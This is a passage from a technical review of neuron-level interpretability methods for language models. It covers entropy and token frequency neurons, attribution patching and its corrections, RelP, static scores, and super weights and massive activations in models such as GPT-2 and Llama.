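where V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values. With k = 12, a random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. A neuron with a ρ of 0.9 has 81% of its squared length in those 12 directions. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through the normalisation.

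LogitVar and ρ both detect the same thing, but ρ requires choosing k. A sharp drop in the singular values, as in GPT-2 Small, makes the choice easy. For other models, the researchers used the bottom 1% of directions, such as 40 out of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B. Every unembedding matrix has a bottom 1%, even if the singular values there are not especially small, so a high ρ is hard to interpret without checking them.

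It is not clear why training leaves these directions almost unused. Stolfo's team suspected dropout, which randomly switches off entries of the residual stream. This encourages a model to store information redundantly, which would leave fewer independent directions in W_U. They compared two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, trained with and without dropout on the residual stream. The singular values of W_U were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. This supports the idea for one small model, but the team did not measure whether the dropout version had more or stronger entropy neurons.

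The space may have more than one use. In 2024, Nicola Cancedda, whom Stolfo's team cites, connected the same bottom directions with attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their attention on the first token.

### Results in other models

The team repeated the tests on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Each model had a group of last-layer neurons that wrote mostly to the bottom 1% of directions. In LLaMA2 7B, removing such neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token. The mechanism also works with LLaMA's RMSNorm, because it depends only on the division step of normalization.

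The normalisation explained about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen, so a neuron with the typical weights of an entropy neuron may act mainly through the logits. Model size does not explain the difference, since the largest and smallest of these models are both in the 80% group. The researchers suspected that differences in architecture and training settings were the cause, but did not investigate them in detail.

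The samples for the larger models were also small. Those for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B had 30 sequences of 256 tokens, or 7,680 tokens, less than a third as many as for GPT-2 Small.

### Confident mistakes and repeated text

To learn when an entropy neuron matters, Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small. They clipped its activation to the mean, which removed only above-average activity, and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron's activity slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly and greatly lowered it on some that the model got confidently wrong. In one passage from C4, the model predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes". The text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. Neuron 31.3228 in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

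A model can become very confident on repeated text. When a passage occurs a second time, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. The team built 200-token inputs by joining two copies of a 100-token sequence from C4. As expected, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

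Clipping neuron 11.2378 to its average from the first half made the entropy in the second half fall further, by up to 70%. Without this neuron, the model would have been far more certain that the repetition would continue. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons make the model a little more confident in repeated text. The term "entropy neuron" covers both neurons that raise entropy and neurons that lower it.

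A verbatim repetition of 100 tokens is unusual, so the researchers also collected 1,000 natural passages in which a sequence of six tokens occurs twice. The effect of 11.2378 was in the same direction but weaker, and entropy fell by up to 20%. Both percentages are maxima, and the average change over all ordinary text would be smaller.

Another neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly in the first few tokens of a repetition. For example, after "Mr. Smith" and then a second "Mr.", the next word could well be a different name, and the neuron makes the model's prediction less certain. The natural repetitions were short, so the neuron was active throughout them. Testing only long repetitions would have understated its role.

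#### What activates neuron 11.2378

To find what activates the neuron, the researchers then forced single induction heads to attend only to the first token, as many heads do when they have nothing to copy. Switching off head 1 of layer 5 in this way reduced the average activation of 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of two other induction heads made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level in the first half. Other heads from layers 5 and 6 had little effect when switched off.

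The neuron seems to respond to repetition, whatever the text is. Replacing the layer 5 head's output with its average over repeated text, which erases the identity of the copied tokens, lowered the activation only from about 9 to about 8. But adding the same average output in the first half, where nothing was repeating, barely activated the neuron, so other components must contribute as well.

Attribution was misleading here too. A head's direct contribution to a neuron is the dot product of the head's normalised output with the neuron's input weights. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contributions were not especially strong and often had the wrong sign, meaning that a head directly lowered the neuron's activation even though switching the head off also lowered it. The MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10 and a head in layer 11 contributed strongly, and probably relay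 the induction heads' signal.

### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which are the best guess when it has no information about the context. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that adjust how close the prediction is to these frequencies. They used Pythia 410M because its training data, the Pile, was public, so they could count the tokens. They first confirmed that the model's predictions tend to be closer to the token frequencies when their entropy is high.

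They described the direction of token frequency in the space of logits as

v_t = log(frequency of t) − average of log(frequency) over all tokens

Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare tokens less likely, and adding a negative multiple does the reverse.

The ablation experiment follows the same plan as the one with the frozen divisor. The researchers set a neuron to its mean and recorded the new logits l′. They then restored the part of the original logits l that lies along v:

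l″ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

The change in loss from l to l′ is the total effect, and the change from l to l″ is the effect that remains when the neuron cannot act along the frequency direction.

For three tokens with frequencies of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, v is (0.69, 0, −0.69). If an ablation changes the logits by (−1, 0, 1), the whole change lies along v and the correction cancels it. If the ablation changes them by (−1, 0, 0), the correction adds (0.5, 0, −0.5), which leaves a change of (−0.5, 0, −0.5).

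In Pythia 410M, some last-layer neurons lost a substantial part of their effect after this correction. Removing these neurons moved the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies about as much as removing some entropy neurons did. The team called them token frequency neurons and found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect in the clearest cases. But in GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the distance from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did. OpenAI has not released that model's training data, so the team estimated the frequencies from a sample of 500 million OpenWebText tokens.

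Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons change the logits directly, so direct logit attribution can detect them. But their effect is spread over the whole vocabulary, so the few tokens at the top of a neuron's list give a poor idea of what it does. Comparing the entire list with v is more informative.

On ordinary text, raising the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies and makes it less confident. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this with output weights that lower the logits of common tokens. According to Stolfo et al., this works because the model on average favours common tokens even more than their frequency justifies.

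In repeated text, the same neuron had the opposite effect on confidence. Its activation rose in the second occurrence, and clipping it increased entropy. The paper does not explain the reversal. Suppressing common tokens may spread out a prediction when the leading candidates are common words, and sharpen it when the model is copying a rarer word. In either case, the neuron's effect on entropy depends on the prediction, even though it always shifts the logits in the same direction.

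### The same weights without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning, which amounts to permanently freezing the divisor. If the explanation above is right, entropy neurons should stop working in such a model. The researchers ranked the neurons in each original model, its copy without LayerNorm and its fine-tuned control copy, and the same neurons ranked highest in all three.

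In GPT-2 Medium, the top three entropy neurons were 23.1083, 23.1108 and 23.3144. Mean-ablating each one changed the loss in the original model, with the largest change for 23.3144, but this effect disappeared in the copy without LayerNorm.

The result mainly confirms the algebra, since a vector in the null space cannot affect the output of a linear final step. But it also clearly shows how a weight-based search can fail. The neurons in the copy still had large norms and low LogitVar, and the screen still selected them, although removing them did almost nothing. The effect was also weaker in the control copy, where the mechanism was intact, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

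Removing all three neurons from the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only about 0.1%, so a search based on average loss would probably have missed them.

The copies without LayerNorm were overconfident. For GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell about 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the top three entropy neurons could explain roughly a quarter of this drop, if removing them has a similar effect in both settings. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

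#### A weaker and reversed effect in GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues also removed the top three entropy neurons from larger versions of GPT-2 with their LayerNorms in place. The effect on entropy was about ten times smaller in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Small and had the opposite sign. The neurons make GPT-2 Small less confident and GPT-2 XL more confident.

The researchers suggested that the null space may be less well defined in larger models. The singular values of W_U fall off sharply in GPT-2 Small but more gradually in GPT-2 XL, so GPT-2 XL has no clear boundary between directions that affect the logits and directions that do not. A neuron that writes near this boundary would change some logits as well as the divisor.

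The GPT-2 comparison does not show that entropy neurons generally have less effect in larger models, because it covers only three neurons per model. A larger model might spread the same function over more neurons, in which case removing a fixed number would have less effect. Stolfo's team also tested LLaMA2 7B, which has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and found that about 80% of the effect of its entropy neurons still went through the normalisation. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because it concerns the route of the effect rather than its size.

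### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Earlier studies found that post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models. Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons cause this overconfidence. They applied their screen to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and to post-trained versions of these models.

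Most of the neurons selected in a base model were also selected in its post-trained versions. The shared neurons had similar ratios of the norm to the logarithm of LogitVar. Du's team concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

The comparison covered only weights, so it supports the narrower conclusion that post-training apparently did not create a new set of entropy neurons or change the directions of the old ones. It could still have changed how active they are. The activation of 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on an attention head six layers earlier, and small changes in many earlier components could make an entropy neuron fire more or less often without altering its output weights. The copies of GPT-2 without LayerNorm are even stronger evidence that weights alone do not establish function, since their entropy neurons kept the usual weights but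 lost their function.

One could test this directly by measuring the neurons' activations in both models on the same texts, then setting the activations in the post-trained model to their values in the base model. If the difference in entropy shrank, post-training would have changed how the model uses these neurons, but if it stayed the same, the neurons would not be responsible for the difference.

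### Applying the test to larger models

The ablations above reach 7 billion parameters, and the comparison of weights reaches 8 billion. Neither the 80% figure for LLaMA2 7B nor the reversal in GPT-2 XL is a safe guide to a much larger model, or to one with a different normalisation. The mechanism itself requires only a division by the length of the residual stream and some directions that the unembedding almost ignores. Both are easy to check:

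1. Compute the singular values of W_U, including the scale of the final normalisation, and look for a sharp drop at the end.
2. Compute the norm and LogitVar of every last-layer neuron. If the model rescales the output of its MLP block, as Gemma 2 does, use the rescaled output weights.
3. Ablate the candidates with the divisor free and with the divisor frozen, and do the same for random neurons with equally large norms.
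4. Record the signed change in entropy and how often the top token changes, in addition to the change in loss.

If the singular values decline gradually, the first two steps may still produce a list of candidates, but the third is needed to tell whether they act through the normalisation. In Gemma 2, removing a neuron with a long output vector also changes the divisor of the extra normalisation after the MLP block, which enlarges or shrinks the contributions of every other neuron in the block. An ablation that freezes only the final divisor would include this rescaling in the neuron's measured effect on the logits.

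Entropy neurons outside the last layer are harder to identify. A vector that has little direct effect on the logits through W_U can still affect later attention heads and MLP blocks, as it might for neuron 22.2882, so measuring its effect with the norm frozen no longer isolates the effect of normalisation. One would also have to freeze the later components, then release them one at a time.

Entropy is also only a rough proxy for confidence, as Stolfo's team acknowledges. A model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer, which gives a high entropy even if the answer is not in doubt. The experiments measured single next-token predictions, so a large effect on entropy does not show that these neurons affect how sure a model is of a fact or a line of reasoning.

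## Searching thousands of neurons by patching and gradient estimates

Ablating every neuron of GPT-2 Medium separately on 100 prompts would take nearly 10 million runs, and the same test on the 31B Gemma 4 model would take about 130 million. A neuron may matter at only one word, and testing every position in the text separately would take even more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

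To avoid most of these runs, researchers either find an important layer first and test only its neurons, or estimate every neuron's effect with a quick calculation and run the exact test on those with the highest estimates.

### Narrowing to one layer: the "an" neuron

A model that writes one token at a time has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In 2023, a team at a hackathon looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. Their prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted "a".

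The team then used activation patching. They ran the lemon prompt again, but overwrote one component's activation with its value from the apple prompt. If d is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", the result is

recovery = (d_patched − d_lemon) / (d_apple − d_lemon)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "an". Counterfactual ablation does the reverse, putting the lemon value into the apple prompt. It tests whether the component is needed for the behaviour, while the hackathon team's patch tests whether the component is enough to restore it.

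When the team patched whole MLP blocks, layers 0 and 31 stood out. The MLP block in layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the team chose layer 31, where the logit lens also showed a sudden jump towards "an". They then patched its 5,120 neurons one at a time. Patching the 36 MLP blocks and then these neurons takes 5,156 runs, compared with 184,320 for patching every neuron in the model individually.

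Neuron 31.892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference. Patching the whole block, including that neuron, recovered 49%.

One neuron can beat its own layer because neurons in the same block work in parallel, and some of them push the other way. Patching the block adds this vector to the residual stream:

Σ_j (n_j,apple − n_j,lemon) × w_out,j

If the effects are additive, the other 5,119 neurons contribute −1 percentage point in total. They may all be nearly irrelevant, or some may contribute +20 points and others −21. But the effects may not be additive, because later layers and the final normalisation are nonlinear, and this alone could produce a gap of one point.

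Cancellation is also the main risk of searching by layer. If two strong neurons in a block had opposite effects, patching the block would change little, and the search would miss both.

The patching result covers one pair of prompts, so the team made two further checks. They multiplied the neuron's output weights by the unembedding, and "an" scored far higher than ordinary tokens such as "any" and "had". The capitalised and unspaced versions of "an" also scored high. No other neuron in the model had as large a product with "an".

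They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text from the Pile. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an", and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. The relation was noisy at lower activations, possibly because other neurons also promote "an". GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times in the text.

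Together, the weights and the patching results are good evidence that neuron 31.892 promotes "an". The check on natural text shows only a correlation, and the team did not measure how many of those 1,500 predictions would change without the neuron.

They then tried to find such neurons from weights alone. Neuron 28.1921 seemed specific to "though", but it also promotes "however", so its activation was a poor indicator of when the model would predict "though". They next searched more strictly for pairs in which the neuron stood out among all neurons for its token, and the token stood out among all tokens for its neuron. The best match was neuron 33.4142 with the token "i". In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token.

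### Estimating every ablation from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces thousands of separate patches with one calculation. Let M(n) be the chosen measure, such as the loss or a logit difference, as a function of one neuron's activation n, with the input and all other activations in its layer held fixed. For a small change, a curve is close to its tangent, so

M(n_new) − M(n) ≈ (n_new − n) × ∂M/∂n

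Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives ∂M/∂n for every neuron at every position in one backward pass. Estimating each neuron's effect then takes one multiplication. When n_new comes from a matched prompt, the search takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The same formula estimates the effect of zero ablation with n_new = 0 and of mean ablation with n_new = n̄.

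If M is the logit of token t and the normalisation divisor s is frozen, the gradient for a neuron in the last layer is (W_U w_out)_t / s, and the estimate exactly equals the frozen-norm effect. For earlier neurons, the gradient also includes the slopes of all paths through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

If the divisor is allowed to change, the estimate can also detect entropy neurons, though only roughly. In the earlier example with two logits, zeroing such a neuron raised the first logit by 1.37, from 4 to 5.37, while the gradient predicts an increase of 1.78. But if we start with the neuron zeroed and estimate the effect of restoring it, the search would miss the neuron. The gradient there is zero, because a very short perpendicular vector barely lengthens the residual stream.

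### False negatives and their corrections

False positives do little harm because exact patching identifies them, but false negatives are worse because those neurons are never patched exactly. Kramár and colleagues studied two causes of false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturation. Suppose a later attention head splits its attention between two positions and gives the first a share of sigmoid(z). At z = 6 that share is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers z by 8, the share falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.02.

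For patches to a head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions it attends to, the researchers recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for later steps. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two forward passes. It does not help with an MLP neuron that changes a query indirectly, because the estimate for that neuron still uses the gradient to approximate the change in attention weights. The neuron's own activation function adds no approximation error, because the patch changes that function's output.

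The other cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a neuron raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through layer 20, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the effect through layer 20 by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then combines the estimates:

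score = (|estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L|) / (L − 1)

In the example, blocking layer 20 removes the cancelling path and leaves an estimate of 1.00. In a 36-layer model, blocking the neuron's own layer gives zero and blocking any one of the other 34 layers gives 0.01, so the score is (1.00 + 0.34) / 35, or about 0.04. That is still below the true effect but nearly four times the original estimate. The increase may lift the neuron high enough in the ranking to get an exact test.

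Kramár's team call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*. They tried it on a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, paired with a matching prompt for Beijing and China. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. In the three clearest cases, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation, since a direct effect can exceed the total only if other paths oppose it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

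GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts that lead to "a" or "an". Paths that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another, and GradDrop takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. For neurons, the researchers therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for a larger set. However, averaging gives a low score to a neuron that responds to only one of the nouns, even if it is decisive for that noun.

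### Checking the ranking

The next step is to patch neurons exactly, starting with those with the highest estimates. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes they took to find and verify the neurons with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including testing neurons in random order and patching them in blocks. It did only slightly worse on an unrelated pair of ordinary sentences, so it did not depend on carefully matched prompts. The study evaluated how the methods ranked neurons and gives no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

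To check whether the list is missing an important neuron, one can patch random subsets of the neurons outside it. For each neuron, one compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that do not. If the neurons' effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the neuron's own effect, and the spread of the results gives an upper limit on that effect. One can then say, for example, with 99% confidence that no neuron outside the top 1,024 has an effect above a certain size.

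Even a verified ranking holds only for the prompts behind it, and gradient rankings of neurons in Gemma 4 proved unstable.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Many researchers suspected that LayerNorm was a major source of error in these estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their copy of GPT-2 Small that runs without LayerNorm. They compared attribution patching with exact patching on the residual stream before each layer, using 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type. The estimates were no more accurate than those for the control copy that kept LayerNorm, with an average improvement of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The error must come largely from other nonlinear parts, such as attention and the MLP activation functions. Patching the whole residual stream is a far bigger change than patching one neuron, so the experiment does not show how large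 the error is for neurons.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. The next term in the expansion is

error ≈ ½ (n_new − n)² × ∂²M/∂n²

The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is easy to compute, but it predicts this poorly. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's own (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

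Computing the full second-order term reduced the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after it, the usual method, the error fell by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this small reduction to the network being nearly linear in these activations. The percentages alone are not enough to confirm this, because the reduction would also be small if most of the error came from higher-order terms.

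When the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate, the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The method has little practical use for single neurons because it needs extra backward passes for each neuron, while patching that neuron exactly takes one forward pass.

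### RelP and circuits of neurons

Changing the rules of the backward pass can improve the ranking of neurons without adding passes. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues applied one such method, RelP, to individual neurons. Using RelP was one of two changes that led them to find that a behaviour can be described as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have" and not "has". There were four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural versions for choosing neurons and 40 for testing. The researchers kept the k highest-scoring neurons, which they call a circuit, and mean-ablated all the others. With m as the logit difference between the two verb forms,

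faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the value with all the neurons ablated and m_full is the value for the intact model. Completeness uses the same formula, but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Some of the earlier pessimism about neurons arose because comparisons had often used the entries of the MLP block's output vector, after multiplication by W_out (the "down projection"), as their "neurons". Arora's team used the activations before that step and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same performance. They think this is because the activation function acts on each hidden entry separately, which makes the network more likely to give single entries a distinct role. The entries of the output vector don't pass through such a function.

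The remaining gap to autoencoder features closed when they changed the scoring method. They had started with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the old and the new activation, 10 in this case. RelP needs one backward pass. It multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, like attribution patching, but computes that gradient with the following changes:

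- The divisor in each RMSNorm stays constant.
- The attention weights stay constant, so only the information that heads copy can change.
- In each gated neuron, the sigmoid factor of Swish stays constant.
- The gradient through the product of the gate and up branches is halved.

The last rule prevents double counting. With the sigmoid factor fixed at c, a gated neuron's activation is

h = c × (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

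Both factors in brackets grow in proportion to x, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2h instead of h. Without the correction, every gated MLP block on a path would double that path's score, so the score of a path through ten blocks would be 1,024 times too large.

About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. All these tests used the original model, so the simplified rules affected only which neurons were chosen. Neurons also did well without matched prompts, when the researchers measured each activation against zero. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B supported the advantage of activations over MLP outputs. The evidence is strong for this kind of sentence, but the templates are simple and the result is about sets of neurons.

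RelP did not clearly beat simpler methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has five tasks for Llama 3.1. RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as for a version of plain attribution patching, compared with 0.74 for random selection. The benchmark scores connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so it is weak evidence for or against using RelP to find neurons.

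RelP led to at least one neuron with a large effect of its own. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand. Neuron 23.8079 scored highest in a group that seemed to make the model name a capital. On most of the questions, multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

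Because RelP freezes the normalisation divisor, a last-layer neuron that acts only through that divisor gets a score of zero. RelP would therefore miss a pure entropy neuron that ordinary attribution patching might detect. It also freezes attention patterns, so it ignores any effect a neuron has by changing which positions later heads attend to.

### Scores that need no gradients

Static scores use only the weights and the activations from an ordinary run. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score a neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the correct answer t at its own layer:

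score = log p(t | h + n w_out) − log p(t | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output, and p comes from applying the unembedding to h, as in the logit lens. Unlike direct logit attribution, the score depends on which tokens h already makes likely.

They compared it with seven other static scores on trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they set the weights of the ten highest-scoring neurons to zero. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer afterwards.

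| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation size divided by the answer's rank in the neuron's list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank in the neuron's list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
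| Output norm | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size times output norm | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Choosing neurons by output norm had almost no effect, and choosing those that change the residual stream most made the correct answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that neurons with large activations may favour competing answers. The result shows that ranking by norm is a poor way to find the neurons behind a particular answer. High-norm neurons may still be important, because the experiment measured only one token's probability.

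The three best scores are close together, and all use the neuron's effect on the answer token. The comparison did not include gradient methods or single-neuron ablation, so it does not show how many important neurons even the best static score misses.

In Llama-7B, the neurons with the highest scores were almost all in layers 17 to 31. This is partly because the method scores every neuron's output as if no layers followed. To find earlier neurons, Yu and Ananiadou looked for those whose output vectors have a large dot product with the input weights of the neurons already found. They call these "query neurons" and the later ones "value neurons". Removing 1,000 query neurons per question lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Most query neurons had no recognisable topic in their token lists, so a search based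 on those lists would have missed them.

#### One vector for a whole concept

Static scores for single prompts must still be recomputed for each new prompt. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) avoid this in *NEAT* by averaging the prompts first. For hate speech, they averaged GPT-2 Large's final-layer vectors for 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments into one "concept vector". They fed this vector into the model in place of a token, removed each neuron in turn, and added up the absolute changes in the log probabilities of a list of hateful words. The number of tests therefore depends on the number of neurons, not on the number of comments.

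Each test sends the layer's output directly to the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it skips all later layers. The input is also unusual because it is an average of the model's own final states, whereas the model normally receives token vectors at that point.

Removing the ten highest-scoring neurons lowered the average log probability of the last word in hateful sentences to −12.2, below the −10.8 that a model would score by guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Kavuri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech, but a score worse than uniform guessing suggests that the removal broke the model's predictions in general. The test used only ten sentences, all from the 2,000 that had produced the concept vector, and included no neutral text for comparison.

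Their results on gender are more specific. They searched for neurons linked to female stereotypes and tested the model on biographies by checking whether it gave more probability to masculine or feminine words. Removing a single neuron cut accuracy on women's biographies from 95.1% to 13.9%, while accuracy on men's biographies fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%. General damage to the model is unlikely to cause such a one-sided change. However, a neuron that slightly raises the probability of all feminine words could have this effect without representing a stereotype, because the test depends only on which group of words has the higher total probability.

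### Choosing a search and an exact test

A search that uses little compute is useful mainly for choosing which neurons to test exactly. The table lists the compute each search needs, the neurons it is likely to miss, and the test that should follow.

| Search | Cost | What it can miss | Exact test to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or ablate every neuron | One forward pass per neuron and prompt | Neurons that matter only on other prompts | Repeat on new prompts |
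| Layer first, then its neurons | One forward pass per layer, plus one per neuron in the chosen layer | Strong neurons that cancel within a layer | Ablate the neuron on ordinary text |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, for all neurons | Neurons affected by saturation or cancelling paths | Patch the top neurons one by one, then random subsets of the rest |
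| Attribution patching with GradDrop | The same, plus up to one backward pass per layer | Neurons affected by saturation | The same |
| RelP | One backward pass after the forward passes, for all neurons | Neurons that act through the normalisation divisor or attention weights | Ablate single neurons in the original model, with nothing frozen |
| Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score | One forward pass per prompt, plus an unembedding step per neuron | Neurons that act through later layers | Ablate single neurons, and random ones from the same layers |
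| NEAT | One shortened pass per neuron for each concept | Neurons that act through later layers, or that respond only to real text | Ablate single neurons on new text, with and without the concept |

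## Neurons and weights whose removal breaks the whole model

In some language models, setting a single weight to zero can turn the output into gibberish. Much of the damage seems to come from losing a nearly constant signal at the first token, which later layers depend on regardless of the text's content. The damage alone therefore doesn't show that the weight stores something essential about language.

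Studies of such damage usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always split its probability evenly among six tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 6.

### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in Llama-7B whose removal breaks the whole model. This weight, which they call a super weight, is entry 3968 of the output weights of neuron 2.7003.

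Their search takes one forward pass on one prompt. In each layer, they record the largest activation entering the down projection (Llama's name for W_out) and the largest entry of its output. Entry j of the output is

y_j = Σ_k W_jk n_k

If one activation n_k and one weight W_jk are both far larger than the others, their product makes up almost all of y_j. The spike in the input is then at neuron k, and the spike in the output is at entry j of the residual stream. The researchers set W_jk to zero and repeat the search until the spikes are mostly gone.

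Most of the examined models had no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini had six, but they belong to only two neurons, 2.808 and 4.2723. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had super weights in the same places as their base models.

The table shows what happened to Llama-7B. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks, on which guessing would score around 30%.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
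|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the super weight shifted probability to very common words. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight had "the" as its top prediction, at 9.0%.

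The last row of the table shows the result of testing one explanation, that the super weight matters because it produces a massive activation. This is an entry of the residual stream that is far larger than the rest and stays the same size through the later layers. Setting the weight to zero shrinks this entry by 75%. Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight, then put the massive activation back in the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

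That figure may be inflated by a copying error. On two of the seven tasks, the reported score after restoration equals the original model's score to two decimal places, while the other five recovered only partly. Without those two tasks, the recovery is 31%. Recovery measured by loss on WikiText-2 is only about 10%.

### From a few neurons to an attention sink

Massive activations usually occur at the first token, which is also the most common attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

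1. The first token can attend only to itself. The early attention heads therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, which turns its vector towards one particular direction. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the vocabulary sets off a massive activation when placed first.
2. In an early MLP block, a few neurons have gate weights and up weights that both point along this direction. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). If both factors grow from 5 to 50, the activation grows from 25 to 2,500. A few unusually large output weights then write the result into a few entries of the residual stream.
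3. The following blocks add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller to those entries. The massive activation therefore persists until a block near the end adds its opposite.
4. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length before each attention block. Since the massive entries account for nearly all of that length, the result is almost the same vector whatever the token was.
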